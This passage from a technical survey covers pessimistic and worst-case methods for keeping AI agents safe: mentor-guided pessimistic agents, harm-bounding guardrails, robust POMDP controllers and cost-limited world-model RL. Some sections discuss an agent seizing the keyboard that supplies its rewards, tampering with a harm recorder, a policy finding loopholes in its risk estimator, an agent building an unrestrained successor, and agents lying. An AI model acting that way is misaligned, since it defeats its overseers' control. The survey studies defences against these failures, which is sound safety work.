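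where V is the true expected discounted reward from history h_t onwards, π_β is the pessimistic policy and π_m is the mentor's. In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor. The probability that it asks for help also tends to zero.

The proof depends on a lemma that, for any β below one, all the models in the set eventually agree with the true model about what will happen under the agent's policy, so the agent stops being pessimistic about familiar behaviour. If copying the mentor still looked better under some model that kept its weight, the agent would keep asking the mentor, and the results would show whether copying was better.

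The theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to predict whether the agent will need a thousand requests or a billion. It also compares the two policies starting from h_t, a history that the agent helped to produce. An agent that had already ruined its prospects could satisfy the theorem, because the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against ruin has to come from the safety theorem.

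### Events without a precedent

The safety theorem concerns an event E, such as a chemical spill, that has never happened. Formally, E is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history enters the set. With the mentor available as before,

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\bigr] \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w^*}$$

where c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. Either the mentor takes the action that makes E happen first, or with high probability E never happens.

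To prove this, Cohen and Hutter consider a second model that copies the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The constant c_E is the ratio of the copy's prior weight to the true model's. Until E happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at c_E.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δw\*, so the copy's weight never falls below δc_E w\*. The models outside the set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the copy must be in the set if 1 − β is at most δc_E w\*. Any policy whose next action would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the mentor takes over.

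The argument holds only if the copy is on the list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and by considering only events that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits. Designers don't have to define the event. In a forum post on the agent, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", for which they only need to bound the complexity of recognising the event.

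The guarantee requires a β very close to one. Suppose w\* is 0.2, c_E is 0.01, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001, so the set must cover 99.99% of the posterior. Complicated events require a β much closer to one. If a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its description, and E takes 20 bits to describe, c_E is about one in a million. The models outside the set can then hold only about one hundred-millionth of the posterior.

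Of the two factors, experience can improve only w\*. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and treating the resulting posterior as a new prior, which could make w\* quite large. This does not change c_E, because no observation before E happens can distinguish the true model from the copy.

E can be "an action that the mentor would never take", provided that a program can check this quickly enough. As β approaches one, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero. The agent still does more than imitate the mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½. At any β, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

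Even its designers are unsure whether an agent this cautious would be useful. In the Cohen and Hutter post, Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful in the paper. They expect an agent that is 99% pessimistic to still act on regularities that the data support with more than 99% confidence, and they think people overlook many of these. Their guess is reasonable, but 99% is much less pessimism than the theorem required in the example above.

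A lower β may be enough in one important case. Suppose the agent could explain its rewards either by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would be terrible under the first explanation and excellent under the second. Ordinary experience supports both, so both are likely to have substantial weight, and a moderately pessimistic agent would not seize it. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally.

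### Letting an adversary choose the model

Cohen's forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism* turns the idea of replacing the posterior with an adversary into a training scheme. The adversary learns a world model from the agent's real data, making the predicted rewards as low as it can while keeping the model's prediction error at most slightly above that of the best model. The agent then trains entirely inside this model. Allowing more extra error has the same effect as a higher β.

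Cohen uses the scheme to argue that such an agent would not lie. Suppose the real data include many lies, all of which earned the lowest possible reward. The most probable explanation may be that people punish only the lies they notice, but a model in which every lie is punished fits the same data, so the adversary can choose it. Inside this model, the agent can try lies that no human has ever encountered and learn that they fail. This is the proposal's most attractive feature, since a trained policy is otherwise least reliable when it takes new actions.

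The argument could fail in two ways: training might not find the model in which every lie fails, or that model might be too complex to fit within the allowance. The post reports no experiment that would settle either question. Cohen also recognises that the agent cannot act at all if the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, and regards this as a graceful failure. One remedy would be to limit pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and use averages for everything else.

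### Caution from a possible large loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the minimum over models. Its agent maximises average reward over the posterior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. This makes the agent cautious, because once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a new strategy and could lose a great deal.

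If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L for ever, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best policy is −1 or lower. This must happen once p reaches 2/(L+1), which is about 0.2% for L = 1,000. So an improbable model can block an action even though the agent averages over its models.

The prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, with weights that halve for each extra bit of program. For any simple event E, it therefore includes a model in which the first occurrence of E starts an endless loss, and no data can refute this model beforehand. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

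$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant C, the reward-maximising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment.

A single precedent from a mentor doesn't remove the protection. The reward-maximising policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log²(n+1) exceeds L · 2^(−K(E)−C). With a large L, the mentors may have to cause E many times before the agent does it unprompted.

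The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor for short stretches, which it starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. This gives a rate of learning, which the 2020 agent lacks. Among the first T steps, the number at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of steps at which a mentor has to take over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w^*}$$

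where γ is the discount factor. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 0.2, the bound is about 161,000 steps. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the safety result requires, and so doubles this bound as well.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they have yet to test an approximation. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a harmless improvement that none of its mentors could achieve. The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

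### A harm bound for each action

Bengio and colleagues separate judging harm from choosing actions. One system proposes an action, and a guardrail rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio motivates this in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* by pointing out that tests before deployment are only spot checks, whereas a guardrail can assess each action in its actual context.

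The guardrail ranks the models by posterior weight, w₍₁₎ ≥ w₍₂₎ ≥ …, and keeps those in the set

$$S_\alpha = \Bigl\{\, n : \; w_{(n)} \ge \alpha \sum_{k \le n} w_{(k)} \,\Bigr\}$$

A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. That combined weight is at most one, so the set contains every model with a weight of α or higher. It can also contain models with lower weights. With α = 0.01, for example, it contains 100 of 1,000 equally weighted models.

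The set has at most 1/α members. Suppose it has N members, and let v be the smallest of their weights. Their total weight is then at least Nv. Each member must have at least α times the total weight to be in the set, so v ≥ αNv and N ≤ 1/α.

Let H = 1 mean that harm occurs. If α < δw\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every possible action a,

$$P_{m^*}(H = 1 \mid h_t, a) \;\le\; \max_{i \in S_\alpha} P_i(H = 1 \mid h_t, a)$$

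The proof starts from the true model's weight, which never falls below δw\* except with probability δ. The weight therefore stays above α, which keeps the true model in the set, so the maximum over the set is at least the true model's value.

This rule can keep the true model in the set using far fewer models than covering a share β of the posterior would require. Suppose the true model has a weight of 1%, and 9,900 others have 0.01% each. Covering more than 99% of the posterior takes 9,802 models. With α = 0.009, S_α contains the true model and just 11 others.

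Bengio and colleagues also adapt their rule of multiplying each model's harm estimate by the model's posterior weight. When observations depend on earlier ones, the largest product must be divided by the floor δw\* to bound the true harm. With a floor of 0.01, any product above 0.01 gives a useless bound, because it is greater than one.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. One model could define H as actual harm and another as recorded harm. While the recorder works, both models fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both probably remain in the set until the recorder first fails. If the model of actual harm counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at tampering, much as the pessimistic agent avoids an unprecedented event.

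### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a decision problem where the agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, or arms. Each of the ten arms has ten known features, each either zero or one. A hidden vector v\*, also of ten zeros and ones, determines which features add to the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its features and v\* have a one, and the actual reward adds noise with a variance of one. Each of the 1,024 possible values of v\* is one model, and all models start with equal weight.

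Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed level, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. This level is roughly the best arm's mean reward, averaged over randomly generated bandits. Without an explosion, an episode lasts 25 steps, or ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, which are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails and thresholds.

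| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True model (a benchmark that cheats) | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than the benchmark |
| Maximum over S_α, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent deaths |
| Maximum over S_α, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
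| Maximum over S_α, α near 0 | Almost every action rejected, few deaths and little reward |
| Model with the largest product of weight and harm | About as conservative as S_α with a low α |

The worst-case rule did not clearly beat the average, partly because the experiment draws v\* from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Averages are most reliable under these conditions. A worst-case rule should help when the prior is wrong, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment also has no hidden state that changes over time, only a hidden model.

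The theory is little help in choosing α here. Each vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. With an α that small, the set starts with all 1,024 vectors, including the one with ten ones, under which an arm's mean reward is the number of ones in its features. By a rough calculation, more than nine arms in ten exceed a harm threshold of 0.1 under that vector, which helps explain why the guardrail rejects almost everything.

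In a separate test without rejections or explosions, larger values of α led the highest estimate in the set to exceed the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. This high overall rate came from safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

### When the prior on the truth is small

The bandit shows a trade-off that applies to the whole approach. To guarantee that the true model stays in the set, α has to shrink in proportion to its prior weight, and the largest possible set grows accordingly. For δ = 0.05:

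| Prior weight of the true model | Floor | Most models at or above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.00005 | 20,480 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00000005 | 20 million |

Any model in the set can cause the guardrail to refuse an action, so a larger set means more refusals. Designers who lengthen the list of candidate models to make sure it includes the true one add to these refusals. If all the models have equal weight, doubling the list halves the prior on the true model and doubles the limit on the size of the set.

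Data can shrink the set, but only if they contradict the models that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Refusals can make such errors permanent, because an agent that never takes an action gets no direct evidence that the action is safe. A mentor could supply that evidence by demonstrating harmless behaviour, an idea Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing from Cohen and Hutter.

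### From single actions to a whole policy

A limit on the probability of harm from each action is much weaker than the same limit on a whole run. If every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of harm within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. This is why the bandit exploded so often at that threshold even when the guardrail knew the true model. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 25 steps would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

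A check on immediate harm can also approve a series of safe actions that leads to a position with no safe action left. The bandit avoids this problem because the agent can always stop, which a car on an icy hill cannot do. Cohen makes a related point in the Cohen and Hutter post: the safety theorem covers actions that cause E immediately, and although "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, recognising it may take more computation than the theorem allows.

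One solution is to change what the critic predicts. Keeping the true model in the set protects every quantity that the models can predict, including the expected total cost of a policy. For world models that predict the effects of any actions, the same argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V_c^{(m^*)}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{i \in S_\alpha} V_c^{(i)}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

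The costs here are counted from the current history onwards. If the right-hand side is at most d and the agent follows π to the end, its true expected cost is also at most d. An agent that replans partway through has to subtract the cost so far from d, because otherwise its total cost could reach 2d.

The bound holds for every policy at once, which matters when an agent trains on it. It can fail only if the true model leaves the set, and the number of policies does not affect the probability of that. A guarantee that held with probability 95% for each policy separately would be of little use after a search through millions of policies, because the search would favour those whose estimates happened to be too low. The policy may also change while the agent collects data, since the floor holds for any way of choosing actions.

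Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for their agent takes the minimum over models at every step instead of once for the whole policy. Like the per-step critic, this can make the agent more pessimistic than their definition requires. An action that causes E still has a worst-case value of zero, and the safety argument still holds, but the agent may turn to its mentor more often.

All of this assumes that the agent computes each model's predictions exactly. A learned critic makes errors, and training a policy against it rewards the policy for finding situations where the critic underestimates harm. Bengio's list of open problems includes how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. This is less of a problem for a guardrail if the agent proposing actions never trains against it. If a policy trains directly on the worst-case critic, the theorems don't protect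 against such loopholes unless someone can bound the critic's error or compute each model's predicted harm exactly, which is possible when the set contains only a few small POMDPs.

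## One controller for a finite set of POMDPs

Several planning methods search for one policy that does well in every member of an explicit finite set of POMDPs, and compute exactly how that policy performs in the member where it does worst. The set can be large, with up to about 131,000 members in the methods' experiments.

These methods provide only part of a worst-case critic. They maximise the lowest expected reward over the set, so harm counts only as lost reward, such as a penalty for hitting an obstacle. None uses a model posterior or a separate cost limit. The designer supplies all the models in advance, and the agent has to deal with hidden states.

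### Two definitions of the same problem

Galesloot and colleagues define a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but have different transition and reward functions. In the multi-environment POMDPs of Bovy and colleagues, the observation functions and starting distributions may differ too. If V_r^(i)(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in model i, both groups want to find

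$$\max_\pi \min_i V_r^{(i)}(\pi)$$

One member of the set is the real environment, and it stays the same throughout a run.

The robot's three microphones differ only in their accuracy, so they form a multi-environment POMDP. To turn them into a hidden-model POMDP, a designer can make the sound part of the hidden state. Each listen then moves the system into a state with a hiss on the left or right, and the microphone's accuracy becomes a transition probability. The observation function just returns the sound, so it is the same for all three microphones.

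Bovy and colleagues prove that a rewriting of this kind always exists. They start from the larger POMDP with a hidden model index and let the models differ only in their first transition, which sets the index. The number of states grows only polynomially. A second construction makes the models share their transitions and differ only in observations and rewards. It simulates every model side by side, and the true model determines which copy the agent observes. The resulting state space can be very large, since three models with 100 states each need a million joint states.

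A worst case over reward also requires a common scale. Bovy and colleagues warn that an expert who uses larger numbers than the others could bias the policy towards that expert's model. Costs have the same problem unless they measure something on a fixed scale, such as the probability of an injury.

Brice and colleagues keep a separate belief state for each model. They have no posterior weights that could shrink the set, so they delete a model only when it gives the latest observation a probability of zero. None of the three microphones ever makes a hiss impossible, so the robot would keep all three models however many sounds it heard.

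### rfPG: improving the policy on its worst model

Galesloot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must cross a small grid to reach an exit. The agent can't see its position, but it can tell whether its row contains an obstacle. A wind sometimes blows it south. The obstacle is in one of three places, and each collision has a reward of −100. A policy optimised for any one of these places collides at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other two. rfPG (robust finite-memory policy gradients) found a policy whose worst-case value corresponds to at most a 2% chance of a single collision.

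The policy is a finite-state controller with memory nodes n. When it is in node n and sees observation z, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). In the grid example, two nodes are enough for the agent to work out where the obstacle is. In general, rfPG chooses the number of nodes by briefly running an existing POMDP solver, SAYNT, on a sample of the models and taking the largest number of nodes used by any of the solutions.

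Once the controller is fixed, its expected reward in model i satisfies one linear equation for each pair of hidden state s and node n:

$$V_i(s,n) = \sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\Bigl[R_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T_i(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{n'} \eta(n' \mid n,z)\,V_i(s',n')\Bigr]$$

Here z is the observation in state s, and the value is zero at the goal. A model with 380 states and a controller with four nodes give a system of 1,520 equations, which a computer solves easily. Solving a separate system for each of 100,000 models after every few updates would take too long.

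rfPG avoids this by exploiting what the models have in common. Moving an obstacle changes only what happens near it, so most actions have the same effect in most models. For each state and action, rfPG groups the models that agree on the result. It then builds one decision problem in which an adversary picks a group each time the controller acts. If the adversary could pick groups freely, the result would be the per-step worst case, which is a lower bound on the reward in every model. A search can use such bounds to discard whole batches of models that cannot contain the worst one. A verification tool called PAYNT carries out the search and returns a single model that attains the minimum exactly.

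The third step improves the controller on that model alone. The equations are exact, so the gradient of the reward with respect to the controller's parameters is also exact. After ten gradient steps, rfPG searches for the worst model again. Galesloot and colleagues chose ten so that the search would take at most three quarters of the computing time. Each gradient step also includes momentum, a weighted sum of earlier gradients. rfPG does not reset the momentum when the worst model changes, which may reduce the back-and-forth between two nearly tied models.

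### Listed models and unseen ones

The experiments use six benchmarks. In the two Obstacles problems, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles in unknown places. In Avoid, the obstacles are moving adversaries. Network schedules data packets, Rover plans a Mars rover's tasks on a limited battery, and DPM manages the power modes of an electronic component.

Galesloot and colleagues compared rfPG with four baselines built from two methods for single POMDPs, SAYNT and gradient ascent. They applied each method either to every model separately, keeping the policy with the best worst case, or to one POMDP that merged the models with equal prior weights, which optimises the average. The full sets were too large for these baselines, so every method also trained on random subsets of ten models. The table gives the best of the four baselines as a fraction of rfPG's worst-case performance, averaged over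 ten subsets. Numbers below one mean rfPG did better.

| Benchmark | Models | States | Best baseline on the ten training models | Best baseline on the full set | rfPG trained on ten models, on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 299 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
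| Obstacles(8,5) | 12,000 | 380 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | 131,000 | 737 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The last two columns are compared with rfPG trained on the full set. rfPG's advantage is clearest on the three benchmarks with the most models. On Network, averaging over ten models did slightly better. On Avoid, rfPG did better after training on ten models than on all 1,600, but the standard errors are about 0.4, so the difference may be due to chance.

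One run on Obstacles(8,5) shows what robustness costs. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average over ten models | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each model, used only in that model | −36 | −96 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent on the average of the ten | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| rfPG trained on the ten | −133 | −149 | −220 |

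Compared with optimising the average, rfPG's average reward was about 14 points lower and its worst-case reward was 24 points higher. An agent that knew which of the ten models it was in would get −36 on average, so not knowing the model reduced reward by far more than either of these differences.

The last column matters most for safety. A controller trained on ten models had an exact guarantee of −149 on those models but fell to −220 on the others. rfPG reached −206 when it trained on all 12,000. Similarly, if an agent draws a few models from a posterior, its worst-case value is exact for those models but may be far too optimistic for the others.

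The choice of training model matters too. Galesloot and colleagues replaced the search for the worst model with a random choice at each iteration. This made little difference on Network, but on DPM the worst-case reward was much lower and fluctuated heavily during training.

### Lexpop: train a network, then check a controller

Each gradient step in rfPG involves the whole state space, which takes too much computation for large models. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, which instead trains a recurrent neural network on simulated runs using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so nobody can compute the network's expected reward by solving a finite set of equations. Lexpop therefore extracts a finite-state controller that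 imitates the network, and PAYNT finds the model on which this controller performs worst. Lexpop adds that model to the collection on which it continues training the network.

Hudák and colleagues test two ways of extracting the controller. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges recorded runs in a tree and merges branches whose later behaviour is statistically similar. The second method, SIG, trains a new network to copy the original network's actions, but restricts its memory to a small number of discrete values. Running the new network on every combination of memory value and observation gives the controller's complete table.

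The appendices to *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explain how training keeps the controller from forgetting earlier models. Lexpop runs 256 simulators in parallel. Once the collection is large, about 60% of them run the most recent worst-case model, 24% run the one before it, and progressively smaller shares run older ones. Training also discounts later rewards and adds artificial ones to help the network learn. The final evaluation uses neither, so a controller can't pass by doing well only on the training reward.

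The next table compares rfPG with Lexpop when Lexpop uses SIG. Each value is the worst-case reward over the full set, given as the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half) of ten one-hour runs. Higher is better.

| Benchmark | Models | States | rfPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
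| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174 | −163 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid (large) | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

rfPG is better on the two smallest problems and Lexpop on the large ones; the difference on the original Avoid benchmark is not statistically significant for SIG. The huge gaps on Drone and Moving obstacles partly reflect a handicap. rfPG couldn't finish even one iteration with its usual controllers there, so Hudák and colleagues reduced them to a single memory node, which means no memory at all.

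Extraction also loses some performance. On the large Avoid benchmark, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the copying network keep a continuous memory, so the limit on memory was the cause. PAYNT can check the controller but not the better-performing network.

For Drone, the reward is the probability of reaching a target. Lexpop's worst-case value of 0.59 is a large improvement on 0.01, but the drone still fails in 41% of runs under the worst model. The best worst case that an algorithm can find may be far from acceptable, so a safety application needs a separate limit on how bad the worst case can be.

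### Optimal mixtures of plans

rfPG and Lexpop look for good controllers without proving that no better one exists. If a problem ends after a fixed number of steps, exact methods can find an optimal policy. A deterministic plan specifies one action after each possible history. Let V_k^(i) be the expected reward of plan k in model i, and suppose the agent draws plan k with probability y_k at the start of a run. Bovy and colleagues compute the best probabilities with a linear program:

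$$\max_{y,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k y_k V_k^{(i)} \ge v \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_k y_k = 1, \quad y_k \ge 0$$

A companion program finds the least favourable prior, the weighting of the models that gives the agent the lowest average reward even when it responds optimally. The two programs have the same optimal value, so each solution proves that the other is optimal.

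The randomness can make a big difference. Brice and colleagues give an example with two models and four actions. Tossing a coin between the best action for the first model and the best action for the second guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Tossing a coin between the other two actions guarantees 0.75, even though neither is best in either model. They also prove that a mixture of at most n plans is always enough for n models.

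The number of plans grows very fast, so both groups discard any plan that another matches or beats everywhere. For problems without a fixed end, Bovy and colleagues combine the linear program with heuristic search value iteration, an established method for solving POMDPs approximately. Their algorithm, AB-HSVI, finds the least favourable prior for the current plans, searches for better plans under that prior, and repeats until its upper and lower bounds on the achievable reward nearly meet.

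Bovy and colleagues tested the algorithm on RockSample, where a robot on a grid looks for valuable rocks, and on a problem about managing an endangered bird. The robust policies earned nearly as much reward as policies made for a single known model, and far more than a policy made for the wrong model. But the computing time rose steeply with the number of models. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, compared with solving each model separately, the algorithm took about twice as long with two models, 18 times as long with three, and 65 times as long with four. In the bird problem, it solved only one of seven instances within an hour when both the transitions and the observations differed between models. It solved five of seven when only the observations and rewards differed.

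The exact algorithm of Brice and colleagues is faster than AB-HSVI. It solved a RockSample problem with 35 models and 574 states over five steps in 13 minutes, while AB-HSVI timed out after an hour. The longest problem it solved had seven steps. With a muffled microphone, the robot's lead-of-five rule takes about 15 rounds of listening on average, so even the small steam-pipe problem may be too long for this algorithm.

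### Adding a cost limit

The linear program needs only one more set of constraints. If C_k^(i) is the expected cost of plan k in model i, the extra constraints are

$$\sum_k y_k C_k^{(i)} \le d \quad \text{for every } i$$

The solution is the mixture with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet the limit in every model. It needs at most 2n plans instead of n, because each model now contributes two constraints. The robot's mixture of leads of four and five is a small example. The number of plans to consider also grows, because an algorithm can discard a plan only if another is at least as good in both reward and cost.

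An existing solver can handle the cost limit d without changes to its code. Brice and colleagues study whether some policy reaches a reward of at least v in every model. Each of the n original models gets a twin with the same transitions and observations, but with a total reward of v + d minus the cost. A policy reaches v in a twin exactly when its expected cost there is at most d. So it reaches v in all 2n models exactly when it earns at least v and keeps to the limit in each of the original n. Repeating the test with higher values of v finds the best reward.

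Brice and colleagues prove that their question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be answered with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and that it is at least as hard as any other question that can be answered this way. The problem for a single POMDP with a fixed number of steps is also PSPACE-complete. This construction doubles the list of models, which leaves the constrained problem in the same class. Requiring the limit in every model therefore doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder, although running times may still be impractical.

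For long problems, rfPG would need a Lagrange multiplier λ. PAYNT would search twice, once for the model with the lowest reward and once for the model with the highest cost. Each gradient step would follow the reward gradient in the first model minus λ times the cost gradient in the second. The second search is already possible, since Galesloot and colleagues note that their method can minimise a worst-case cost. Nobody has reported an experiment with this version. It could fail to find a safe controller even where one exists, because gradient steps may get stuck at a local optimum.

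### What the exact check is worth

Solving the equations involves no sampling, so the only error is numerical, and PAYNT's search covers every model on the list. A designer could instead estimate a controller's risk from simulated runs, but if 512 runs in one model ended without an accident, the true risk in that model could still be 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the test for all 12,000 models of Obstacles(8,5) would take more than six million runs, and some of the estimates would be too low by chance.

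Unlike a learned critic, an exact evaluation also has no errors for the policy to exploit. If training goes wrong, the evaluation afterwards reveals it. Hudák and colleagues saw this on Drone when they trained the network on randomly chosen models. In simulation, the network did much better on its training models than the extracted controller did in its exact worst case, so the simulations alone would have overstated the system's robustness.

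The guarantee applies only to the controller PAYNT checked, so the agent has to use that controller rather than the network it came from. The guarantee also requires models small enough to write down state by state. The largest here has 262,000 states, which is far too few to describe an environment the agent sees through a camera.

A finite list is also awkward for expressing uncertainty about a number. If the microphone's accuracy could be anything between 0.65 and 0.85, a robust POMDP can include the whole range. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training a controller on one POMDP from within such ranges and finding the POMDP that is worst for that controller. The method can evaluate the controller exactly, despite the infinite number of models, because each probability may vary independently within its range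 and change at every step. Like any per-step worst case, this can overstate the danger. Independent ranges also cannot express links between unknowns, such as a muffled microphone giving poor readings at both doors, whereas a finite list can, because each model specifies all its probabilities together. Like rfPG, the method has no posterior or cost limit, and it minimises expected cost.

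## Worst-case cost in world models learned from images: LAMBDA, CERL and ActSafe

An agent that observes its environment through 64 × 64 colour images, each containing 12,288 numbers, cannot use the exact checks in rfPG and Lexpop and has to learn its world models from the images. A group at ETH Zurich has built three systems that do this under a cost limit: LAMBDA (2022), CERL (2024) and ActSafe (2025). All three use pessimistic cost predictions, but they differ in where they take a maximum over the models, and the image version of ActSafe does not take one.

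### Compressing images into a latent state

The three systems share a type of network called the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. It replaces the history with a latent state, a fixed-length list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Part of the latent state is a memory g, which follows from the previous latent state and action:

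$$g_t = f(g_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The rest, x, is random. While the agent is acting, an encoder network draws it using the latest image o. While the agent is imagining, there is no image, so the model draws x from its own prediction:

$$\text{acting: } x_t \sim q(x_t \mid g_t, o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{imagining: } x_t \sim p(x_t \mid g_t)$$

Suppose a robot drives past an obstacle, which then leaves the camera's view. The memory can retain the obstacle's position, while the random part covers what the robot can't predict, such as what stands behind the next corner. Hafner and colleagues found that planning needs both. A purely random state has trouble retaining information over many steps, while a purely deterministic state can represent only one future and has errors that a planner easily exploits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this design as a common structure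 for latent world models.

Training maximises, at each step,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ln p(o_t \mid g_t, x_t)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,q(x_t \mid g_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(x_t \mid g_t)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards latent states from which the model can reconstruct the image. The second uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to penalise the gap between what the model predicted before receiving the image and what the encoder inferred afterwards. A good model's predictions therefore need little correction from new images, which makes imagination possible. Other networks predict reward and, in the safe versions, cost directly from the latent state, so the agent can imagine thousands of sequences without generating any images.

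The latent state serves as a belief state, but nothing guarantees its accuracy. The reconstruction term sums errors over all pixels, so a distant hazard that covers only a few of them has little influence on it. LAMBDA partly compensates by training its cost predictor to classify steps as safe or unsafe, with extra weight on the rarer unsafe steps.

One recurrent state-space model is still only one world model, so the agent needs several to represent epistemic uncertainty.

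### LAMBDA: the highest of five estimates

LAMBDA gets its world models from SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). As training adjusts the network's parameters, SWAG tracks their running average and spread, and fits a normal distribution to them. Each draw from that distribution is a slightly different world model. SWAG needs less memory and computation than training several networks separately, which is why As and colleagues chose it, but draws from a single training run may well share errors.

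With S as the set of sampled models, LAMBDA's objective is

$$\max_\pi \max_{i \in S} V_r^{(i)}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \in S} V_c^{(j)}(\pi) \le d$$

The two inner maxima are separate, so the optimistic reward estimate can come from one model and the pessimistic cost estimate from another.

LAMBDA replays stretches of past experience and infers a latent state for each step. From each of these states, five sampled models simulate 15 steps under the current policy, and the critics estimate the reward and cost after that. For each starting state, LAMBDA keeps the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, rather than taking each maximum once for the whole policy.

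This procedure differs from a worst-case critic over listed POMDPs in two ways. First, all five models start from the same latent state, so they can differ in what they predict but not in what they infer from the history. In the microphone example, the same two hisses justify different beliefs about the steam under different models, which a shared starting state cannot represent. Second, each model contributes only one imagined sequence, so LAMBDA's highest estimate reflects chance as well as model uncertainty. If the estimates were normally distributed, the highest of five would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean even if the models were identical.

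The policy update uses an augmented Lagrangian, a variant of the multiplier method. With C as the pessimistic cost estimate, LAMBDA subtracts

$$\lambda\,(C-d) + \frac{\mu}{2}(C-d)^2$$

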